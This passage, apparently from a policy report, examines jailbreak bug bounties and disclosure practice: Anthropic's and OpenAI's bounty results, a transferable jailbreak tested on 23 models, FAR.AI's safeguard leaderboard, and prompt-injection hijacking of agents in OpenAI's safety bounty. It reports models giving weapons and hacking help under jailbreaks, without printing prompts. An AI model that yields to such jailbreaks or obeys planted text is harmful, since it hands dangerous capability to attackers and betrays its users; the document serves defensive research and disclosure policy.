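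The grader made mistakes as well. It refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, including 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26 per cent of submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again, and it regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped at the last level.

### Higher rewards and new classifiers

Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 in May 2025. Invited participants attacked an unreleased update of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May. On 22 May they moved to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

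Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give results for four successive sets of classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably come from the May bounty, since the model and the type of safeguard match. Participants in these campaigns now faced eight questions, and the top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the eight questions with half the detail the unguarded model gives.

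| Safeguard and model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks from the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after an average of 27 hours' work |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together, on Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours' work |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one, on Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None |
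| The version for everyday use, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None, in about 1,736 hours |

Anthropic used successful attacks to improve the design. They showed that checking only the request or only the answer could miss harm that was plain when both were checked together, so the company combined the two checks. The combined classifier needed 50 per cent more computing. Anthropic then reduced this in two steps, until the version for everyday use needed 3.5 per cent of the computing of the original pair of classifiers. In a month-long trial, that version refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

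Anthropic also changed the bounty between rounds, which makes the rows of the table harder to compare. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones and their checklists for practice. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and it added 5 per cent to the reward for each answer at least three quarters as detailed as the unguarded model's. These changes may have drawn effort away from the partial attacks that make up most of the high-risk count.

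### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began paying for universal jailbreaks in 2025. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions on biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

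Applications opened on 25 August and testing began on 16 September. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) notes that the company had already deployed GPT-5, so a winning prompt would have exposed a weakness in a product people were using. Anthropic's invited participants had mostly attacked safeguards that were not yet released.

The next round came in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the list to five biology questions and dropped the prize for using several prompts. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding assistant.

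A shorter list of questions is easier to beat if the questions are equally hard. A prompt with a 70 per cent chance of getting an answer to each question, independently of the others, would get answers to all ten about 3 per cent of the time and to all five about 17 per cent of the time. OpenAI may have chosen harder questions.

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The new reward applied to GPT-5.6 and, until 27 July, to GPT-5.5. The company did not explain the increase, but it might make the work more attractive to professionals. Someone who expects to need 100 hours and has a one-in-five chance of success would earn an average of $50 an hour from a $25,000 reward and $100 an hour from a $50,000 one.

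OpenAI announced the new programme without saying whether anyone had won the earlier rounds, and participants in all three had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

### Fable 5 and hacking tasks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that block offensive hacking as well as weapons questions. Before the release, it opened a bounty on the hacking safeguards with Gray Swan, which runs contests in attacking AI systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, describes the bounty.

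Participants had to get the model to complete hacking tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so if a participant failed, the likely cause was the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill. A jailbreak counted as universal if it unlocked most or all of the tasks at once.

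A private group attacked Fable 5. Participants in a public contest attacked Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model given similar safeguards, and had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Participants could use other tools and models as long as the model under attack did the main intellectual work. Anthropic announced at the launch that the external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

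The UK AI Security Institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, made some progress much faster. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes use it for several steps of an automated attack, but they could not reliably complete a long task. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the time taken to compare Fable 5 with other models.

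Anthropic published *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* three days after the launch, when a report of a narrower jailbreak led the government to restrict the model. The company said that governments, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total testing the model. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic thought it likely that someone eventually would. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, again reported that nobody had found one and announced a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking skills.

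### When nobody wins

A bounty with no winner still gives some information about how hard a safeguard is to break. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour, with each hour of work equally likely to produce one, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. For the 3,000 hours spent on Anthropic's prototype, this gives a rate of about 3 in 3,000, or one find per 1,000 hours. This is a 95 per cent upper bound, because at any higher rate the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would have been below 5 per cent.

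The table shows how the chance of an empty result changes with the true rate.

| True rate of universal jailbreaks | Finds expected in 3,000 hours | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 hours | 30 | Practically zero |
| One per 500 hours | 6 | 0.25 per cent |
| One per 1,000 hours | 3 | 5 per cent |
| One per 3,000 hours | 1 | 37 per cent |

The test is therefore good evidence against an easy jailbreak but poor evidence against a difficult one. Even at the bound of one find per 1,000 hours, 25 people would find one jailbreak on average in a 40-hour week. For Fable 5, the 1,000 hours of the external bounty give a bound of about one find per 330 hours, which is about a week's work for eight people.

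The assumption of a steady rate is also wrong, because a beginner is less likely than an expert to find a jailbreak in an hour of work. Anthropic's invited participants ranged from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters. If the people capable of finding a universal jailbreak had supplied only 300 of the 3,000 hours, the bound for people like them would be one find per 100 hours.

Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a team at the UK institute broke one model in about ten minutes with a known attack, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. The team had broken every model it had tested. Davies expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences improve, so a rate measured in one year may not hold in the next.

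Results also depend on how the hours are divided among participants. Spread over 183 people, 3,000 hours is about 16 each. The universal jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues recorded took an average of 27 hours against one system and 100 hours against another. Thirty people working 100 hours each might have found something that 183 people working 16 hours each would miss. Some participants surely worked far longer than the average, but Anthropic did not publish each person's hours.

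All four people who passed all eight levels of Anthropic's public challenge finished in the last two of its seven days, so the company would have had no winner to report if it had closed the challenge after five. If each of them had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of this would have been two sevenths to the fourth power, or about 0.7 per cent. They had probably built on what they learned earlier in the week, and the prizes announced on the third day may have encouraged them to put in more hours.

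The challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, and the prototype test produced none in about 3,000. A difference of one find is too small to establish, on its own, that the prototype was stronger. If both systems had a true rate of one find per 3,700 hours, the prototype test would still have produced none about 44 per cent of the time. The systems and questions differed, so the true rates may have differed too.

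The same caution applies to Anthropic's classifiers for everyday use. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the everyday version would have produced about one, and none roughly a third of the time. The everyday version had one high-risk vulnerability, where the earlier rate would predict nearly four. This is better evidence of progress, but chance would produce a result that good about one time in nine. Cunningham and colleagues present the everyday version as the most robust of the four, which is plausible but based on very few finds.

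A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that exist, as happened with the two-stage system on Claude Opus 4, which passed suspicious chats from a lightweight classifier to a stronger one. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty results reflect only the people who accept the terms, and the most capable attackers may not be among them.

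A company can still learn from a bounty that nobody wins. It can rule out easy attacks, compare two safeguards if it keeps the rules the same, and collect partial jailbreaks that point to weak spots. It can also check a modest claim, such as Anthropic's expectation that Fable 5's hacking safeguards would withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. Outsiders can check such claims only if the company publishes the hours spent, the number of active participants and the partial results, as Anthropic did for its prototype. OpenAI's announcements include none of these, so the public would learn little even if nobody won the $50,000 prize.

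Finding no jailbreak for weapons questions is also little evidence that a model's safeguards hold on other subjects. Davies gives the example of a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests, because the developer had concentrated its defences on biology. The result is no evidence about other companies' models, because each of these bounties covered only the sponsor's own systems.

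## 2025 and 2026: jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models

Someone who won a bounty from Anthropic or OpenAI for a jailbreak that also worked on Google's Gemini would still need to warn other companies. In spring 2025, CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models, much as it handles software bugs that affect many vendors.

### The CERT/CC note

In January 2025, the CERT Coordination Center published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, a note about a jailbreak of a single OpenAI model. On 25 April, it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. David Kuzsmar had reported one of the two, which worked on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Jacob Liddle had reported the other, which worked on all of these except Meta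 AI.

Almost identical text worked on every service, which CERT/CC took as evidence of a weakness common to many AI systems. It rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but warned that the risk of an attack was higher because they worked across services.

| Company | Date of CERT/CC's notice | Days until publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
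| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | | |

X had about a third as much time as the first five companies, and none of the companies had the 90 days common in software. Microsoft has no entry, although Copilot is on both lists of affected services. CERT/CC may have overlooked Microsoft, or it may have expected OpenAI's fix to protect Copilot, which relies heavily on OpenAI's models.

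DeepSeek replied that the model had made up the "internal parameters" it appeared to reveal. The company called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as not affected by Kuzsmar's jailbreak but still listed it among the affected services.

CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. However, of the seven companies it had warned, it printed a statement only from DeepSeek and marked the status of the other six as unknown. Unlike a normal software advisory, the note did not show which products were still vulnerable. The public record contains little evidence of what the companies did in response to the warning.

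Public databases can list affected models without waiting for their makers to reply. AVID (2026), the AI Vulnerability Database, has an entry for a jailbreak that an anonymous finder reported on 19 February 2026. The entry lists models from at least six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and rates the jailbreak a significant risk.

### Barton-Cooper's jailbreak

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, found a transferable jailbreak by accident. On 9 September 2025, while working on ways to monitor AI agents, he realised that a prompt he had planned to publish with the project's code could be misused. After two or three hours of changes, the prompt worked reliably as a jailbreak on one model. About three days later, he had confirmed that it worked without adaptation on three of the four leading models of the time. The jailbreak was also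 universal, because the same text worked for almost any harmful request.

In 2026 he published a larger test of 23 models from seven developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which makes Grok) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). It included no OpenAI models. The oldest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the newest was Grok 4.5, released in the summer of 2026.

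Barton-Cooper sent each model 179 requests from ClearHarm, a collection of harmful questions about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. He sent every request once on its own and once inside the jailbreak. Where a model allowed it, he ran the test both with and without reasoning, in which the model works through a request at length before it answers.

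Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers with StrongREJECT, a guide for scoring harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing they are. Barton-Cooper counted only answers with a perfect score. The table gives results for 14 of the 23 models.

| Model | Success with reasoning off | Success with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |
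| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 99% | No reasoning mode |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | One answer in 179 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | One answer in 179 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

At their weaker setting, the nine most vulnerable models gave perfect-scoring answers to between 84 and 100 per cent of the requests. Five of the nine were open-weight.

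The three recent Anthropic models gave no successful answers. By the same calculation as for an empty bounty, no successes in 179 attempts makes a true rate above about 1.7 per cent unlikely. This holds for one jailbreak only, and the models may still discuss such subjects without it. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when Barton-Cooper sent them without the jailbreak, usually explaining that the information was already public.

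An overall percentage can also obscure a model's weakness to one type of request. With reasoning off, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 hacking requests but only 35 of the other 150.

An automated grader produced these figures, so small differences between models mean little. Barton-Cooper estimated that about 1 per cent of the recorded successes were borderline cases that the grader misjudged. On inspection, Muse Spark's one success and the five from Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning on were arguably not jailbreaks. But errors of this size cannot explain the gap between 99 per cent and zero.

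The grader did not establish whether the instructions would work. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read some of the biological answers from Gemini and Grok. Some were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the biologist judged that the models had given extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous subjects.

### Telling the developers

Barton-Cooper began notifying developers in September 2025, using official channels where he could find them and informal ones otherwise. SpaceXAI's bounty excluded problems with model behaviour and directed people to an email address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say he emailed that address in October with screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

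Google and Meta also excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argued that fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist and pointed users to reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither let the reporter describe a jailbreak method, and the form came with a warning that Google might not act.

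OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports on weapons-related jailbreaks only through their invitation-only bounties, and the secrecy terms left it unclear whether a participant could warn another company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they needed personal contacts, which most outside researchers do not have, to get the right team's attention.

Barton-Cooper gave the prompt to the affected developers he managed to contact. He reported that some had fixed the problem while others had kept releasing new models without addressing it. He did not say which companies had done which, but his test results give some indication.

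Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak when he first tested it, between September and November 2025. In his later test it gave successful answers to only 11 per cent of requests. SpaceXAI had probably strengthened the model's safeguards after its release, as the Grok models' visible reasoning now often included a biological-risk flag just before a refusal. The company has not confirmed that it acted on his report. It may have done so despite its silence in October, or the timing may be a coincidence.

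Google released its Gemini 3 models after Barton-Cooper had begun notifying developers. These models resisted the jailbreak better than Gemini 2.5 had. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better still, but with reasoning off it gave 28 answers that the grader scored as perfect. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in 2026, had almost no resistance. Barton-Cooper has not published which Chinese developers he reached, so the result alone does not show that DeepSeek ignored a warning.

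He published his findings more than ten months after the first notices. He withheld the prompt, the details of how it worked and the names of the components that mattered most for each model, but AI safety institutes and affected developers could ask for the full version. He recognised that publishing each model's success rate could steer attackers towards the most vulnerable models. He published the rates anyway because he thought defenders and the public needed the comparison, and every technique in the prompt was already public.

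### FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards

Barton-Cooper tested one jailbreak on many models. Adam Gleave's research non-profit, FAR.AI, ran 1,500 jailbreaks on a few leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues built them by combining 67 simple techniques, most adapted from public sources (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500.

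The team tested the models in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026 with 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and hacking threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in any one subject. This standard is easier to meet than Anthropic's bounty test, which had far fewer questions but required answers to all of them. To save money, they first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per subject and dropped it if fewer than half worked.

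| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the tester's combinations worked on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch summary, puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok on hacking, its weakest subject, at $24. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because the team never found a universal jailbreak for the two strongest models. The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for estimating what a criminal would spend.

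FAR.AI also used an automated grader, and its errors probably made the counts too low. Five staff members labelled 600 answers by hand. Compared with their labels, the grader wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless answers and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks. In biology it missed 33 per cent. If it missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. The misses are probably uneven, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Even so, finding no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that none exist.

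Timm and colleagues acknowledge the undercount but argue that it does not change the ranking, since the grader's error rates were similar for the models they could compare. The gap between 385 and zero is also too wide to result from these error rates. The zeros do not cover adaptive attacks, which use a model's replies to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left these out because of their cost, although they expect such attacks to work better against strong safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention another universal jailbreak that did get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

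Grok 4.5 almost completely resisted Barton-Cooper's prompt, yet FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks for it than for any other model it tested. A developer can therefore block a reported jailbreak and remain exposed to many similar ones. Someone who retests only the original prompt would conclude that the repair had worked. For this reason, Timm and colleagues recommend that developers turn each reported jailbreak into a reusable test and try it in combination with others.

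Before publication, FAR.AI sent frontier companies an unredacted report so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It also gave the affected companies full transcripts of the jailbroken answers. The public report gives the totals but omits operational details. FAR.AI had advantages that Barton-Cooper lacked, since it tests unreleased models for several developers, including OpenAI, and has contacts at others. It therefore also has a working relationship with a company it ranks. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies dispute how severe its findings are and set their own timetables for repairs.

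Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair objection to comparing raw counts, since FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct, but it is a weaker explanation for why Google's model had 231 universal jailbreaks in the tester's set while two rivals had none. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to WIRED.

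### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

Pliny the Liberator, who publishes jailbreaks under that name, claimed in July 2026 to have a jailbreak that worked on all models, but said it would be withheld. Outsiders cannot test the claim without the prompt. FAR.AI's results from the same month do not rule it out, because the tests in which no attack succeeded used only fixed attacks.

Withholding a prompt keeps it away from attackers, but developers cannot fix the flaw unless the finder sends them the prompt privately. Someone else may also find the flaw. Pliny, working independently of Barton-Cooper, had earlier got past GPT-5.2's safeguards with a similar jailbreak.

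### When nobody can recall the model

With reasoning on, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 blocked all 179 of Barton-Cooper's jailbreak attempts before returning any answer. Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick answered 178 of them, and Meta cannot add a filter to copies running on other people's computers.

People who run their own copies can also turn off protections that the model does have. They choose whether reasoning is on, and in Barton-Cooper's test Kimi K3 refused every request with reasoning on but answered a fifth of them with it off. Timm and colleagues point out that these users can also interfere directly with how the model produces its answer. An embargo on a jailbreak gives little protection against them, since they have other ways past the safeguards.

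*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and found them brittle against adversarial testing. FAR.AI's leaderboard team then exploited this weakness, using a jailbroken copy of V4 Pro to draft harmful requests and sample answers for grading. Proprietary models had often refused even to rate the requests.

Notice can still help people who use an open-weight model through a hosting company, because the host can screen requests and answers. Kien Do, of the security firm Trend Micro, tested a jailbreak that hosts can block with a simple check on incoming messages. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service already had the check, but both open-weight and closed models were vulnerable on providers that lacked it. A warning sent only to the model's developer might not reach these providers. The situation resembles CERT/CC's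 vertical cases, except that there is no patch for everyone downstream to install.

A report can also lead the developer to train its next model differently. With reasoning off, the jailbreak success rate fell from 99 per cent on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 20 per cent on Kimi K3. DeepSeek made no such progress between V3.2 and V4 Pro. Nobody has published evidence that Barton-Cooper's notices contributed to Moonshot's improvement. Copies of Kimi K2.5 remain in use, so an embargo that lasted until K3's release would not have protected them. In such a case, a coordinator would do better to end the embargo once the main hosts have had time to add filters.

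## 2026: broader safety bounties, their exclusions and their secrecy terms

Most of the developers Barton-Cooper tried to warn had no suitable channel for his report. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic opened new channels, but these mostly cover the products built around a model, such as agents that browse the web for a user. Jailbreaks of the model itself still go mainly to private bounties, whose participants agree to keep their findings secret.

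### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for AI problems that could cause real harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities. Much of it covers agents, which are products that act on a user's behalf.

The main category is hijacking, in which an attacker plants text where someone else's agent will read it, such as on a web page, and the text makes the agent leak private information or do something harmful. An email assistant that forwards private mail on a stranger's instructions would qualify. OpenAI also pays for reports of its agents doing forbidden things at scale on OpenAI's own website, and for reports of other harmful actions if the reporter can show that material harm is plausible. Researchers may test connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links models to outside tools, but they must follow the terms of whoever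 runs those tools.

Two more categories protect OpenAI more than its users. The first covers model output that reveals proprietary information about how OpenAI's models reason. The second covers ways to evade account bans, bypass controls on automated use, or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide which accounts to trust.

A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify, which makes triage easier. An analyst who tries a qualifying attack five times has at least a 97 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, against 23 per cent for an attack that works one time in twenty. But the rule excludes some serious attacks. One that works 30 per cent of the time would hijack about 300 of every 1,000 agents that read the planted text, and the 700 failures might do the attacker no harm.

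Reporters also need many trials to show that an attack meets the threshold. If an attack's true success rate is 40 per cent, ten trials will produce five or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. A hundred trials will produce 50 or more only about 3 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's examples of excluded jailbreaks are minor ones that get a model to use rude language or to repeat information anyone could find with a search engine, but the exclusion also covers serious jailbreaks. OpenAI refers people who find those to its occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons.

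OpenAI may pay case by case for flaws outside the listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A flaw that makes a chatbot recommend dangerous drug doses would probably meet the first condition, but the second might be hard to meet because the remedy could be more training rather than a single change.

### Moving reports between the two teams

OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the reports together and may move a report from one bounty to the other, depending on its subject and which team owns the problem. A finder who picks the wrong programme therefore need not start again. The security bounty covers flaws that give someone access to data or features beyond their permissions.

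The choice of programme can make a large difference to the reward. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations for fixing them. The security bounty can pay many times more. If a web page tricks an agent into handing over a customer's files, the safety team could treat this as data theft by prompt injection, while the security team could treat it as a failure of access control. OpenAI decides which programme applies, and rewards in both are at its discretion.

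The gap widened in November, when OpenAI raised its security rewards. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the average increase was more than fourfold, measured at the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings. A critical vulnerability in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the coding assistant Codex or the API, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional critical findings can still earn up to $100,000, and bonuses of up to $72,000 bring the maximum to $172,000. OpenAI pays these bonuses for high-quality reports and to regular contributors, and it plans short campaigns with their own bonus funds for newly launched features.

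These rewards are for security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software. Someone who got ChatGPT to explain how to make a biological weapon would have to join the private biology programme, where a universal jailbreak earns $50,000. A security report with a reliable demonstration can give engineers most of what they need to write a patch, and Pogorelec reports that OpenAI gives this as a reason for rewarding good demonstrations. The difference in rewards does not mean that OpenAI considers a software bug more dangerous.

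### What the other developers accept

The table compares the main programmes as of late 2026. The entries for Meta and SpaceXAI follow Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account from August.

| Programme | What it accepts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking and other harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls; up to $7,500 | Excluded, apart from separate private bounties |
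| OpenAI security bounty | Security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products; up to $172,000 with bonuses | Not covered |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Excluded; reports go to an email address |
| Anthropic channel for Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills; no payment | Accepted on this subject only |
| Google AI bounty | Abuse and security problems in AI products; top reward of $20,000 or $30,000 in different reports | Excluded; Google points to reporting tools in its products |
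| Meta | Conventional security problems | Excluded |
| SpaceXAI | Conventional security problems | Excluded; reports go to an email address |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Flaws in generative AI models from many developers | Accepted |

In May 2026 Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne and told researchers to send everything to its paid bounty. That bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but Anthropic invites people to report these problems by email with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them.

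Besides the email address, Anthropic has offered a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that unlocks chemical or biological weapons information. But *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, the short page that introduced the form, does not mention payment, a time limit for replies or terms for publication.

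The reporting channel that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 when it restored the model has clearer terms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

Anthropic has also published a list of what the model's safety classifiers should block, which helps a finder judge whether a bypass is worth reporting. The classifiers should always block work on ransomware, malware and the sabotage of power or water systems. For now they also block techniques that professional testers use legitimately, such as developing exploits, because Anthropic cannot yet confirm who is asking. Anthropic does not intend them to block debugging or fixing known vulnerabilities. Getting Claude to reveal its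 system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it, does not count because Anthropic publishes those instructions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the open hacking channel and the closed weapons bounty to outside pressure. Anthropic had just lost access to its own market after a reported hacking jailbreak, so it had a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well. The timing supports this explanation. Anthropic may also consider a leaked biological jailbreak harder to recover from, although that would justify keeping the prompt secret more than banning any mention that it existed.

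Google began a separate AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that researchers had already earned more than $430,000 for vulnerabilities in Google's AI products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a maximum of $30,000, which probably includes bonuses. Google uses one reward table for abuse and security problems, and one panel gives each report the highest reward it qualifies for under either heading. A finder therefore does not lose money because of how Google classifies a problem, which could happen at OpenAI.

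Meta and SpaceXAI pay mainly for flaws such as those that let attackers steal company data, get into other people's accounts or bypass login checks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose outside experts grade AI companies on safety, gave Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D- for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+. The panel seems to have given little weight to paying for jailbreaks, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay for them and Google does not, yet all three got the same grade.

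0DIN, a bounty programme run by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, accepts the jailbreaks, prompt injections and training-data leaks that many developers exclude. It also tests each new model against every attack that has worked before, which could reveal jailbreaks shared by several companies' models. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* says the programme had 11 ways past Fable 5's safeguards before the publicised jailbreak. The number does not show how serious they were, and 0DIN was advertising its own service. Such findings help a developer only if 0DIN shares enough detail to reproduce them.

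### Safe harbour and its limits

Under the safe harbour in Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy, the company will not take legal action over research that, in its sole judgement, is a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Researchers must go no further into a system than they need to prove the flaw, keep no data, leave other people's accounts alone and make no threats. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days.

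The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 was more protective than Anthropic's, because a developer would need evidence that a researcher had broken the rules before taking legal action. Under Anthropic's, the company decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if someone follows the guidelines, so the difference would matter most in a dispute.

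Safe harbour matters most for jailbreaks because testing for them often breaks a developer's rules. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it, and developers forbid that request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a safe harbour in a security programme may not clearly protect this work when the programme excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's promise covers research that follows a policy that puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic also invites people to email it jailbreaks, which suggests that it would not want to sue someone who did so, but a careful lawyer would ask for written confirmation.

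### Secrecy in the private bounties

The private bounties pay for jailbreaks that the public programmes exclude, and their participants sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's agreement for the April 2026 biology bounty covers every prompt, model answer, finding and communication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after it has fixed the jailbreak.

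Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense while it still works, because anyone who reads a prompt for weapons information can use it at once, without writing any code, and the answers may themselves be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to agreements that have no end date and cover more than the dangerous details. They think such agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public.

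Barton-Cooper and Gleave's most serious objection concerns transferable jailbreaks. If a participant in OpenAI's bounty discovers that a winning prompt also works on Gemini, the agreement covers both the prompt and the finding, so the participant would need OpenAI's consent to warn Google. OpenAI might consent quickly or warn Google itself, since both companies belong to an industry group with an agreement to share safety information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the participant's position legally ambiguous and do not cite a case in which a company refused permission. But an unclear rule may discourage an unpaid researcher who cannot afford a lawyer.

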